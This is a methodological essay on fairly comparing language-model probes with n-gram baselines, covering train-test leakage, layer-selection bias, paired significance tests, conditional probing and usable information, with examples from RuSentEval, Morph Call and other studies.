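Both classifiers need the same labelled training texts, since extra labels can improve an n-gram classifier considerably, as they did in Lee and Kondor's work on toxicity. Any preprocessing must also be fitted only on the training texts. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake-news dataset, calculates the inverse document frequencies from the training set and applies them unchanged to the test set. Including the test texts would give the classifier information about which words are common in them. Kazei follows the same rule for probes, using only the training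 folds to fit the step that reduces each hidden state to 16 numbers.

A random split isn't enough if the dataset contains near-duplicates. In the data for *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), each example has two versions with opposite labels. A random split often puts one version in the training set and the other in the test set. A probe that matches the test example to its near-copy then predicts the copy's label, which is wrong for the test example. At layer 8, the probe's accuracy was 24.4%, far below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 56%.

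Near-duplicates split between training and test data can also greatly inflate a probe's score. One probe in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* takes the difference Δ between the hidden states of two replies. Each pair of replies provides two rows of data, Δ and −Δ, with opposite labels. The probe's output for −Δ is minus its output for Δ, so a probe that has learned one row in training gets the other right in testing without learning anything general. The probe scored 84.5% when the rows were split at random, but between 56.5% and 61.5% when both rows from each pair were kept on the same side of the split.

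Texts that look different can have nearly identical hidden states. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a control experiment with two models fine-tuned on random parts of a dataset. A probe should have found little to distinguish them, but its AUROC was close to 1.0. Averaging the hidden states of short or formulaic answers had produced near-copies, which the random split spread across training and test folds. Keeping near-copies in the same fold removed this leak between training and test data.

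Duplicates in the test set tend to help n-grams more than vectors from a language model, so they can make the two look equal when the vectors do better on new text. *Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) compares the two on assigning purchases to categories. In four comparisons, classifiers using TF-IDF were 13 to 24 points more accurate on repeated descriptions than on new ones. With sentence embeddings from a small language model, the difference was 10 to 20 points. In finding the most similar known purchase, the embeddings led TF-IDF on new descriptions by 5.6 points on one dataset and 2.7 on another.

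Grouping doesn't always change the result. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) probes for errors in reasoning, using several variants of each problem. Keeping all variants of a problem in one fold changed the AUROC by at most 0.003 for each of five models. Such a small difference makes the original result more convincing, and the check requires only one more round of training.

### A weak baseline in *RuSentEval*

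It is hard to know in advance which n-grams suit a label, so a fair comparison tries several kinds and reports the strongest, as McKenzie and colleagues did. The three n-gram baselines in *RuSentEval* show how much the choice can affect accuracy. Here are their accuracies in percent with a linear classifier.

| Task | Characters | BPE tokens | SentencePiece tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian tense | 97.7 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
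| Russian subject gender | 74.4 | 34.8 | 38.0 |
| Russian subject number | 90.4 | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| Russian conjunction type | 96.9 | 95.4 | 95.5 |
| Russian gapping | 82.7 | 80.4 | 80.6 |
| English tense | 84.2 | 70.8 | 74.2 |

Guessing would give 50% on tense, and about 33% on subject gender if the data cover all three Russian genders. The sub-word baselines barely beat that, which is suspicious because the sub-word pieces of a sentence contain nearly all its letters, and common verbs and pronouns are often single pieces. One of the study's examples for subject gender begins with "On" ("he"), which shows the subject's gender.

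In *Morph Call*, baselines with the same two tokenizers do nearly as well as the character baseline at predicting whether a single word has a grammatical feature. For Russian number, the character baseline reaches an AUROC of 0.97 and both sub-word baselines reach 0.96. Predicting whether a word has number at all is easier than telling singular from plural, so these scores don't prove that the sub-word baselines should have done well on tense. On whole Russian sentences with the wrong number on the verb, the character baseline scores 0.64 and the sub-word baselines score 0.48 and 0.50.

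One hypothesis is that the processing of the sub-word pieces removed word endings. That would explain why the same baselines do so well on conjunction type, where whole words like "chto" ("that") reveal the label. A default setting in scikit-learn, a common tool, could have this effect. Its vectorizer drops punctuation and single characters when it counts words, according to its reference page, *sklearn.feature extraction.text.TfidfVectorizer*, and an older edition of that page. This doesn't affect character n-grams.

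Suppose a program splits "spal" ("slept") into "spa" and "##l", where "##" is multilingual BERT's mark for a piece that continues a word. If the program joins the pieces with spaces and passes them to this tool, the tool ignores the hash signs and drops the single letter "l", which is the verb's past-tense ending.

However, this setting can't be the whole explanation, because it would keep two-letter endings such as "-la" and "-li", as well as verbs that are a single piece. It would also remove the dash that often marks a missing verb, yet both sub-word baselines score about 80% on gapping. Mikhailov and colleagues used scikit-learn to build the word-order task. For the baselines, they report the n-gram range, the vocabulary limit and the tokenizers, but not the tool that counted the pieces or its rule for separating tokens. The endings hypothesis therefore remains unconfirmed. The study's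 code is public, and anyone who can rebuild the baselines from it could test the hypothesis by checking whether the endings are missing from the list of n-grams.

Another possible cause is too little training. Mikhailov and colleagues trained every classifier for five iterations, whether its input was a hidden state or a list of up to 150,000 n-grams. Five iterations might be enough to learn a few frequent conjunctions, but perhaps not tense, which is spread over thousands of different n-grams.

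Results for word content support this explanation. A linear classifier choosing among 1,000 possible words needs 1,000 weights per input number, which makes 768,000 weights for hidden states with 768 numbers and 150 million for the full list of n-grams. The training set has only 100 sentences per word. Character n-grams reach 49.2% in Russian and 47.3% in English, although word counts reached 97.8% on the same English task in 2018.

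The need to identify long words from fragments explains part of this, but not the low score of the linear classifier on averaged fastText vectors. In the 2018 study by Conneau and colleagues, a classifier on such vectors got 91.6% on English word content. In *RuSentEval*, the linear classifier got 18.1%, and one with a hidden layer got 63.3%. The vectors may differ somewhat between the studies, but the hidden-layer result shows that they contained much more of the information than the linear classifier extracted. On English sentence length, though, adding the hidden layer lowered the fastText score from 65.2% to 49.1%. This instability is another sign that the training was inadequate.

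Character n-grams score only 64.0% on Russian sentence length, mostly because TF-IDF scaling removes much of the information about length. A baseline that counts tokens would be almost perfect, and one that reduces each word to its dictionary form and looks for the 1,000 target words would solve the word content task. The probes' leads of 32 and 39 points on these two tasks therefore don't show that the encoders add any information to the text.

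Using the same training settings for both classifiers can favor one of them. A hidden state is a short list of numbers that are almost all nonzero, while an n-gram vector is long and almost all zeros, so the two classifiers may need different regularization penalties and amounts of training. The researcher should train each until its validation score stops improving. If the researcher searches over layers and penalties for the probe, they should also search over n-gram types, vocabulary limits and penalties for the baseline.

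### Choosing and averaging layers

Choosing a probe's layer by its test score biases that score upward. Mikhailov and colleagues report each encoder's best layer and don't mention choosing it on validation data. Taking the best of five encoders with 12 layers each means choosing from 60 scores.

With 10,000 test sentences and an accuracy near 77%, each score has a standard error of about 0.4 points. If all 60 probes were equally good and their errors unrelated, the highest score would be about 2.3 standard errors, or 1 point, above their true accuracy. The actual bias from picking the best probe is probably smaller, because the probes share the same test sentences and tend to make similar mistakes. Even so, it could account for the probe's 0.8-point lead on the gender of the object. It can't explain the n-grams' lead on voice, because it raises the probe's score.

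Two recent studies measured this bias. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) finds that the highest layer score exceeds the score of a layer chosen on other data by 0.1 to 1.9 points of accuracy, depending on the task. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which probes models of brain recordings, finds a much larger bias. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, a middle layer that had seemed better than the model's output was actually worse.

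*Nested cross-validation* avoids the problem without a separate validation set. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses it on 444 programming tasks, as follows:

1. Set aside a random 20% of the tasks for testing.
2. Divide the other 80% into five folds, and use cross-validation to choose the layer and the strength of the penalty.
3. Retrain the chosen probe on the whole 80% and score it once on the 20%.
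4. Repeat with 50 different random splits and average the scores.

Layer 30 was chosen most often, but in only 16 of the 50 splits, and layer 29 was chosen in 13. Several layers seem to be about equally good, which makes choosing by test score more likely to pick a layer that scored best by luck.

If the training and test data come from different sources, the researcher can choose the probe's layer by ordinary cross-validation on the training data, as in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) chooses a layer on validation data and keeps it for the comparison with the text baseline, which prevents a second search for the layer with the largest lead over that baseline.

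Averaging over layers, as in *Morph Call*, puts the probe at a disadvantage. The study's probes for number and gender generally don't reach their full performance until the middle layers, so the earlier layers lower the average. For German number, multilingual BERT averages 0.93 and character n-grams score 0.95. If, for example, four layers scored 0.89 and the other eight scored 0.95, the average would be 0.93 even though the better layers tied with the n-grams. The average describes the whole network, but a comparison with the best n-gram baseline needs a single layer chosen on validation data.

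### Sampling error

On Russian voice, character n-grams are right on 78.2% of the test sentences and the best linear probe on 77.7%. To tell whether this 0.5-point gap could be chance, one can start with the standard error of a difference between two independent accuracies:

SE = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

With p₁ = 0.782, p₂ = 0.777 and n = 10,000, the standard error of the difference is √[(0.1705 + 0.1733) / 10,000] = 0.0059, or 0.59 points. The 0.5-point gap is less than one standard error. The 95% confidence interval runs from a lead of 1.6 points for the n-grams to a lead of 0.6 points for the probe.

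This formula assumes that each classifier had its own random sample of sentences. In fact, both classified the same 10,000. Some sentences are easy for both and others are hard for both, and these don't affect the difference in accuracy. Only the sentences that exactly one classifier gets right matter. If the n-grams alone are right on b sentences and the probe alone on c, the gap is (b − c) / n, and its standard error is

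SE = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

For voice, b − c must be 50, but the published accuracies don't reveal b and c themselves. The table shows three possibilities.

| Only n-grams right | Only probe right | Standard error in points | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,744 | 1,694 | 0.59 | 0.9 |
| 525 | 475 | 0.32 | 1.6 |
| 225 | 175 | 0.20 | 2.5 |

The first row shows what we would expect if the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, and it gives the same standard error as the unpaired formula. In the last row, the classifiers mostly fail on the same sentences, so the n-grams' small lead is unlikely to be chance. McNemar's test, the usual paired test for accuracies, compares (b − c)² / (b + c) with 3.84, where b and c are the numbers of sentences that only one or only the other classifier gets right. With a gap of 50 sentences, the result is significant if b + c is less than about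 650. A paired test could therefore break the tie on voice, but it needs both classifiers' answers to each sentence.

A *paired bootstrap* serves the same purpose for AUROC. The researcher draws a random sample of the test texts with replacement, scores both classifiers on it, records the difference in AUROC, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval for the true difference. If the test set contains groups of related texts, the researcher must draw whole groups instead of single texts. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) resamples questions rather than answers, because answers to the same question aren't independent, and it uses the same samples for both sides of a comparison.

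The variation between cross-validation folds is a rougher guide. Kazei also reports a range over 30 random subsamples of questions, but warns that this range doesn't measure the uncertainty from having a limited set of questions. Testing on a new set could change the result by more than that range.

On a small test set, a probe and an n-gram classifier can appear tied even when their true accuracies differ. The English subject-number task in *Morph Call* has 60 test sentences, so the difference between two accuracies near 75% would have an unpaired standard error of 8 points, and even a true difference of 15 points could easily go undetected. The task's 471-sentence training set is also too small for a stable result. When Eger and colleagues compared sentence encoders using logistic regression, results from different training sizes agreed well only from about 10,000 examples upward.

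### A procedure

1. Decide which text the model has read at the point where the probe takes its hidden state, and give the baseline the same text, including any truncation.
2. Find duplicates, paired versions and texts from the same source. Assign whole groups to training, validation and test sets, and check that no group appears in more than one.
3. Train several baselines on the probe's training texts. Include character and word n-grams, the model's own sub-word pieces, and simple numbers such as length. Print some of the n-grams to check that endings and punctuation are still there.
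4. Tune the probe and the baselines on the validation set until neither improves. Choose the probe's layer and the strongest baseline there as well.
5. Test the baseline on a task it should solve, such as finding a given word. If it fails, fix it before comparing it with the probe.
6. Score the chosen probe and the chosen baseline once on the test set, and save their predictions for every text.
7. Report both scores and a paired confidence interval for the difference, resampling whole groups where there are any. Call the result a tie only if the interval includes zero and is narrow enough to rule out a difference that would matter.

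## What does a tie show, and what does it leave open?

When a probe and an n-gram classifier score the same in a fair comparison, the probe's score is not evidence that the hidden states contain anything about the label beyond the information in the n-grams. Anyone who claims that the model represents the property needs other evidence.

A model may still have the property when a probe only ties with an n-gram classifier. For example, one chatbot might work out a user's age from everything the user writes, while another only keeps track of which words have come up. If every teenager in the dataset mentions homework and every pensioner mentions grandchildren, a probe will score close to 100% on either chatbot, and so will an n-gram classifier. We therefore can't use the tie to determine which chatbot we have. The same is true of the published probes for user attributes. Garg notes that a proper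 test would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

Ties at low scores are also ambiguous. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) looks for the layers at which a linear probe can predict the correct option of a multiple-choice question before the model answers. Its baseline always picks the most common answer label. According to the paper, accuracy near this baseline does not show that information about reasoning is absent. The information could be in another token's hidden state, or in a form that a linear probe can't extract.

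### Equal accuracy, different errors

A tie also doesn't show that the two classifiers rely on the same information. Suppose an n-gram classifier and a probe each get 90 of 100 texts right. Half the texts are positive, and errors are equally common in both classes. The table shows three ways the errors could overlap and how much uncertainty about the label remains on average.

| Errors | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Bits left after the n-gram classifier's answer | Bits left after both answers |
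|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the same ten texts | 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| On different texts | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

If both classifiers fail on the same ten texts, they always give the same answer, and the probe adds nothing. If they never fail on the same text, they agree on 80 texts and are right about all of them. On the other 20, one of them is right but nothing indicates which, so the average uncertainty over all 100 texts is 0.20 bits. The probe's answers then add 0.27 bits to the information in the n-gram classifier's answers.

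Even so, combining the answers would not raise the accuracy. Picking a side at random on the 20 disputed texts gives ten correct answers on average, which, added to the 80 texts both classifiers get right, makes 90 again. Accuracy improves only if the classifiers also report probabilities and tend to be less confident when they are wrong.

*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) reports a simple baseline that scored about as well as the probes, but for different reasons. The study probes sentence embeddings for the number of propositions in a text. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.810 with the correct number, higher than two of the three probes. Longer texts contain more propositions, so a baseline can do well without detecting any. When the researchers controlled for length, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49, while established psycholinguistic measures fell to zero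 or below.

Whether a result looks like a tie can also depend on the measure. When the same study compared a probe with human annotators, the probe's correlation was 0.032 higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but the confidence interval included zero. The probe's average error was clearly lower, at 1.53 propositions against 2.03 for one annotator predicting another. The researchers still call the comparison a tie, because the probe was scored against a cleaned-up reference and the annotators against each other's noisy counts.

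### Adding hidden states to the baseline

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, propose a direct test for information that the baseline lacks. They train one probe on the baseline's features B and another on B together with the hidden state h, and subtract:

gain = score(B and h) − score(B and zeros)

One probe receives B and the hidden state, and the other receives B and zeros, so both have the same number of inputs. Comparing them measures only what the hidden state adds to B, without penalizing it for lacking information that B already provides.

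Subtracting two separate scores can give a very different result from the conditional gain. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes the part of speech only for words whose spelling doesn't settle it. Take 100 words, each used as a noun or a verb, of which 10 could be either. A probe on word identity gets the 90 clear cases right and half of the other 10 by guessing, for a total of 95. A probe on the representation gets the 10 ambiguous words right and half of the other 90 by guessing, for a total of 55. Subtracting 95 from 55 gives −40, which looks like a complete failure. But a probe with both inputs gets all 100 right, so the conditional gain over word identity is +5.

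Hewitt and colleagues used a model's input embeddings as B. Their results for ELMo, in bits of information about each label, are below.

| Property | Subtraction, layer 1 | Subtraction, layer 2 | Conditional gain, layer 1 | Conditional gain, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Grammatical relation | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
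| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, the first layer's lead over the second shrinks from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. About half of that lead came from information that is already in the input embeddings and is less accessible in the second layer. In RoBERTa, a later model, subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that this loss is mostly of information available from the embeddings, while information that depends on context lasts much longer. With perfectly trained probes, the conditional gain could never be smaller than the plain difference, so the 0.17 for sentiment must reflect training or sampling error.

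The same method works with n-grams as the baseline, but a classifier that receives 100,000 sparse n-gram weights and 768 dense numbers may need a different penalty for each group. A simpler version gives the probe only one extra input, the n-gram classifier's score for the text. That score has to come from cross-validation, because an n-gram classifier scores its own training texts more accurately than new ones.

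Conditional probing can turn an apparent tie into a gain, but it is less likely to turn an apparent gain into a tie. Garg shows that, with ideal predictors, the normalised score U never overstates what the hidden states add to the simple inputs, but understates it if the hidden states have discarded useful information that the simple inputs contain. With real classifiers and limited data, U can be too high or too low.

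One can check whether the hidden states have discarded information in the baseline by giving the probe both as input and seeing whether it improves. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) does this with probes for whether a sentence is grammatical, adding the probability that the model assigns to the sentence. This helped little because a regression could already recover much of that probability from the hidden states.

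### Information that a classifier can use

Hewitt and colleagues measure *usable information*, a concept from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Ordinary mutual information assumes a predictor with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues instead fix a family V of predictors, such as all linear classifiers, and define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can achieve

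I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the predictor f assigns to the correct label y given the input x. I_V is therefore how much better the best predictor in the family can do with the input X than without it.

Their main example is an encrypted message that reveals an opponent's plans. In principle, the encrypted text contains as much information about the plans as the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader who can't break the code learns almost nothing. By the data-processing inequality, decryption can't add information in the usual sense, but it greatly increases the usable information.

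A language model's layers can do something similar for a linear probe. A linear classifier on n-gram counts can't learn a general agreement rule that would catch the conflict between "labels" and "was" in "The labels on the jars was faded". If a layer computes whether subject and verb agree and stores the result along one direction, a linear probe can detect it. *Data Checklist* (2024), which tests datasets with this measure, compares the effect to how embeddings are easier to learn from than n-grams.

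Usable information includes some familiar measures as special cases. It equals mutual information if V contains every possible function, and it equals the target's variance times R² for a linear regression with a fixed error variance. If two such regressions on the same target tie in R², their inputs therefore offer a linear regression the same amount of usable information, though the amounts could still differ for a more flexible probe.

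*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), a study of how to influence AI systems, also explains a version for single texts, which compares the probability of the correct label with and without the input. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 50% without the text and 90% with it, the text supplied log₂(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.85 bits. If the probability falls to 10%, the result is −2.32 bits, and the classifier would have done better to ignore the text. Sorting the texts by this number for the probe and for the n-gram classifier quickly shows whether they succeed on the same ones.

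### The same score from fewer labels

Usable information depends on the best classifier in a family, and Hewitt and colleagues point out that it doesn't measure how many labels are needed to find that classifier. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov propose a measure that does. In their setup, Alice has a set of texts and their labels, Bob has only the texts, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first block of labels uncompressed. Both then train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses its probabilities to compress the next block. A label takes −log₂ p bits to send if the classifier gives it probability p.

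Here is an invented example with 1,600 labels of two equally common kinds.

| Labels sent | Training labels available | Bits per label, n-grams | Bits per label, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 801–1,600 | 800 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

The two classifiers tie by the last block, but Alice needs 1,001 bits in total with n-grams and 824 with hidden states, because the probe learned faster. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses this total to measure the effort needed to reach a given prediction performance.

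The emotion probes of Bollepally and colleagues suggest how large the difference can be. A probe trained on only 80 descriptions per emotion was 58.7% accurate, while TF-IDF trained on 320 was 54.6% accurate. With fewer than 80, the probe could well have tied with TF-IDF trained on 320.

A tie on one dataset can also disappear on another. An n-gram classifier trained on Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons does so well on them that a probe can hardly do better, but only the probe still does well on translations.

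### How headroom vanishes

Some datasets produce a tie whatever the model represents, because they leave almost no headroom. Headroom can vanish in two ways, and Garg derives a limit on it for each. Suppose the target T depends on the simple inputs O and on a hidden variable Z that must be inferred from further evidence X.

*Weak target sensitivity* means that the target hardly depends on Z, so the floor rises to the ceiling. The headroom can be no larger than

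E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

where L(O) is the fastest rate at which the target changes with Z. *Weak identification* means that the evidence says little about Z, so the ceiling falls to the floor. In that case, the headroom can be no larger than

M² I(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(T))

where M is the most that Z can change the target, and I(X; Z | O) is the information that X adds about Z.

Film reviews can illustrate both. Suppose n-grams capture the literal sentiment of every review perfectly, and sarcasm, which they can't detect, reverses it.

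| Reviews | Floor | Ceiling | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% sarcastic, recognisable from context | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 2% sarcastic, recognisable from context | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 30% sarcastic, not recognisable | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

Only the first dataset could show whether a model recognises sarcasm. The second has too few sarcastic reviews for this ability to make much difference to the results, but a researcher can fix that by collecting more of them. In the third, no reader could spot the sarcasm from the text alone, so the researcher would have to add context, such as the reviewer's star rating, rather than more reviews of the same kind.

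Garg's experiment with small transformers that perform meta-analysis, combining the results of simulated studies, shows how a loss of headroom can look like a fault in the model. Each study had a reported result and a sampling variance σ². The studies' true effects also varied, with a hidden variance τ². The best weight for a study is 1 / (σ² + τ²), so a model that weights studies well has to infer τ² from how widely the results are scattered. The probes predicted the logarithm of the sum of these weights, and the simple inputs were the sampling variances.

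Garg then tested the models on smaller and noisier studies, which reduces the headroom in two ways. First, the hidden variance τ² matters less to the target. Raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 cuts a study's weight from 10 to 1.7 if σ² is 0.1, but only from 0.20 to 0.18 if σ² is 5. Second, τ² is harder to infer, because doubling a study's total variance cuts the information it provides about τ² to a quarter.

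| Measure | Original data | Noisier data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw probe score (R²) | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Conditional gain over the sampling variances | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Exact headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Share of exact headroom recovered (U) | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The conditional gain is as misleading here as the raw score because it fell with the headroom, which shrank mainly because of weak identification. Comparing conditional gains across datasets therefore requires a ceiling, as comparing raw scores does.

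The conditional gains come from linear probes. Garg also divided them by a headroom estimated with linear predictors, which gave a share of 0.95 on both datasets. This is higher than the shares of 0.78 and 0.82 because a linear predictor can't reach the true ceiling even with the full input, so the estimated headroom is smaller.

The models' own estimates of the effect got worse. The largest model's error rose twelvefold, to about twice that of a formula given the true τ². Garg didn't calculate the best estimate possible without knowing τ², so it is unclear how much of this larger error was avoidable.

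### When the probe wins

A probe's win over an n-gram classifier is ambiguous too, since it may come only from word vectors that place "tedious" near "dull". Comparing the probe with a series of increasingly informative baselines helps narrow down the explanation.

| Inputs to the baseline | What a clear lead over this baseline rules out |
|---|---|
| Length and punctuation | That the probe needs only the text's length or format |
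| The above and n-grams | That recurring words and phrases are enough |
| The above and averaged static word vectors | That similarity between words is enough |
| The above and another model's sentence embeddings | That what this other model easily provides is enough |

Averaged static vectors can account for a probe's whole lead over n-grams, as fastText's did for the number of the Russian subject in *RuSentEval*. But when Bollepally and colleagues probed for emotion, their probe on the model's input embeddings scored 54.5%, almost the same as TF-IDF. The layers above the embeddings must therefore be responsible for the 9-point lead of the probe on layer 11. They may have added context or made the meanings of individual words easier to extract.

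*Structured but Silent* (2026) probes Llama 3.1 8B for the capabilities that a user's query requires. On 220 queries whose wording suggests the wrong answer, the probes were 79.1% accurate, while an n-gram classifier and a classifier on sentence embeddings from another model, E5, both scored about 62%. The general meaning captured by E5 was no more useful than n-grams on these queries.

Another language model can also serve as the text-only baseline. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) probes Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for whether their written reasoning will lead to a correct answer, and compares the probes with BERT, which receives only the text. The paper argues that if BERT could predict success, the text alone would suffice. This is right, but BERT's failure would not show that the text lacks the cues, because BERT is a much smaller model and may miss cues that a stronger model would find.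 Hidden states can't contain more information than the text they come from, so a probe that beats a language-model baseline shows that the probed model makes the information easier to use than the baseline model does.

Garg recommends choosing the baselines before looking at the probe's score and reporting the whole series, because the conclusion may depend on which baseline the series ends with, as it did for the colours of Othello discs. The choice hardly mattered when Garg probed a model for the energy of a molecule's highest occupied orbital. U stayed between 0.69 and 0.71 across four baselines, which ranged from a list of the molecule's atoms to a detailed physical description.

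A probe that leads on average may also only tie with the text baseline on one of the labels. The reasoning probes of Jeong and colleagues beat the text baselines on average for all three models. But for passages that break a problem into parts, the text baseline did slightly better on a measure that gives more weight to how many flagged passages are correct. People and models tend to use stock phrases for this step. Jeong and colleagues therefore claim only that words can't account for the probes' overall performance, not that words are irrelevant.

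### Explaining a model or building a detector

A tie weakens the claim that a probe has discovered something inside a model. It may be good news for someone who only wants to detect toxic messages, because an n-gram classifier doesn't need access to hidden states, so it works even when the model is available only through an API. The n-gram classifier saves less computation if the model is already running on the same texts, because a linear probe then adds almost none.

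The tie justifies switching to n-grams only if it holds on new data. In the study by Lee and Kondor, TF-IDF slightly outscored the original probe on jailbreak attempts, but people who write jailbreaks change their wording once a filter blocks it. Matching the vocabularies of toxic and harmless messages also lowered TF-IDF's performance more than the probe's. A developer should therefore compare the classifiers on later messages, other sources and deliberate rewordings, and account for the extra relabelling and retraining if the n-gram classifier needs more frequent updates.

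If the two classifiers make different errors, the developer can also use both. McKenzie and colleagues combined their high-stakes probes with other language models that read the conversation, and many combinations did better than either part alone. They take this as a sign that the two methods pick up partly different information. But adding a prompted Gemma-3-1B, a small model, gave much worse results than the probe alone, so a combination needs its own test on new data.

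## Which tests tell a learned property from word cues?

When the same words predict the label throughout a dataset, researchers can change the test so that those words no longer predict it. Marks and Tegmark trained truth probes on one topic and tested them on another. Others have used misleading wording, hidden or invented words, and models trained on scrambled text.

### Misleading wording

*Structured but Silent* studies requests to a model that can use tools such as a search engine or a calendar. Each request has three labels, with two possible values each:

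- **Source:** whether the model has to look up information, or already has it from the request or its own knowledge.
- **Transformation:** whether the answer needs processing, such as arithmetic or a comparison, or only a fact.
- **World effect:** whether the request changes something, such as making a booking, or only asks for information.

The probes and the text classifiers were trained on the same 1,600 requests. On 920 ordinary test requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right 94.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% for the best text classifier.

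The harder test has 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables it lists. The title suggests that answering requires checking a live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. GPT-5 wrote the requests, and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled them without knowing the intended labels. The researchers kept only requests for which Claude's label matched the intended one and which passed the other checks. The table shows accuracy in percent.

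| Classifier | Source (77 requests) | Transformation (70) | World effect (73) | All three labels (220) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words and word pairs | 61.0 | 44.3 | 79.5 | 38.6 |
| The above and character n-grams | 64.9 | 44.3 | 76.7 | 35.9 |
| E5 sentence embeddings | 55.8 | 55.7 | 75.3 | 37.3 |
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 72.7 | 67.1 | 97.3 | 60.5 |

The probe beats the word-based classifier by 11.7 to 22.9 points on the individual labels. Its lead over the strongest text classifier is smaller for two of them, at 7.8 points (six requests) for source and 11.4 points (eight requests) for transformation. With an unpaired standard error of 7 to 8 points, either lead could be due to chance. The lead on world effect, 13 requests out of 73, is much less likely to be.

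World effect is also the label most closely tied to individual words. The labelling rule is based only on the explicit verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as asking for information even if the user plans to book one. Llama may therefore do better because it knows the meanings of more verbs than the 1,600 training requests contain.

The misleading wording also lowered the probe's accuracy, from 97.3% on ordinary requests to 72.7% for source and 67.1% for transformation, so the probe probably relied on some of the same cues. For all three labels together, its lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 points to 22. But it closed a smaller share of that classifier's gap to 100%, 36% instead of 57%, because the text classifiers' accuracy had fallen so much that the gap was far larger.

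### Hiding the word

A more direct way to stop a classifier from using a word is to remove it. In *Morph Call*, Mikhailov and colleagues tested whether classifiers could predict if a word has a grammatical feature such as number, and character n-grams did about as well as the encoders. A second version of these tasks replaces the word with the blank symbol that BERT-like models learn to fill in. In "Chasy … cherez mesyats" ("The clock … in a month"), the missing word is "ostanovilis'" ("stopped"). The probe receives only the blank's hidden state and must predict whether the missing word has number.

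With the word hidden, XLM-R's probes were right in almost 70% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Multilingual BERT and DistilBERT did slightly worse, and MiniLM did worst. The encoders scored much higher when the word was visible, so most of that higher performance depended on the word itself. Fine-tuning the encoders to label parts of speech helped slightly with visible words, but it mostly lowered the scores for hidden words or made them unstable.

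The probes do recover information from the context, but it may come only from the neighbouring words. In "The … were on the table", the word "were" is enough to show that the missing noun is plural. An encoder trained to fill in blanks also uses the blank's hidden state to predict the missing word, so a probe may be detecting the grammatical properties of the words the encoder predicts.

Mikhailov and colleagues report no n-gram scores for the hidden-word tasks. A suitable baseline would weight words before the blank separately from words after it. Without one, the results show that the encoders use context but don't establish that they use more of it than a short n-gram contains.

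### Invented words

In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell replaced words with meaningless ones to test whether probes for sentence structure rely on meaning. A probe might connect "drank" with "coffee" because people drink coffee, without detecting that "coffee" is the verb's object.

"Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax? Experiments with Jabberwocky Probing" tests probes on sentences containing invented words. The test sentences were made from ordinary English sentences whose structure experts had already annotated, by replacing words with invented ones of the same grammatical form wherever one was available. One result was "I povicated your briticists very much". Function words like "your" and the sentence structure stayed the same. Two kinds of probe were trained on hidden states from BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa for ordinary sentences, then tested on the invented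 ones.

Both probes estimate how many steps separate two words in the sentence's syntax tree. The first probe's score, the percentage of links between words that it gets right, fell by an average of 15.4 points on the invented sentences. BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline using fastText vectors and word positions.

The second probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. Its two simplest baselines do not use the words. One predicts the most typical tree for a sentence of that length, and the other links each word to the next.

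- BERT's lead over the typical tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037.
- RoBERTa's lead fell from 0.074 to 0.017.
- GPT-2 scored 0.580, slightly below the 0.584 from linking neighbours.

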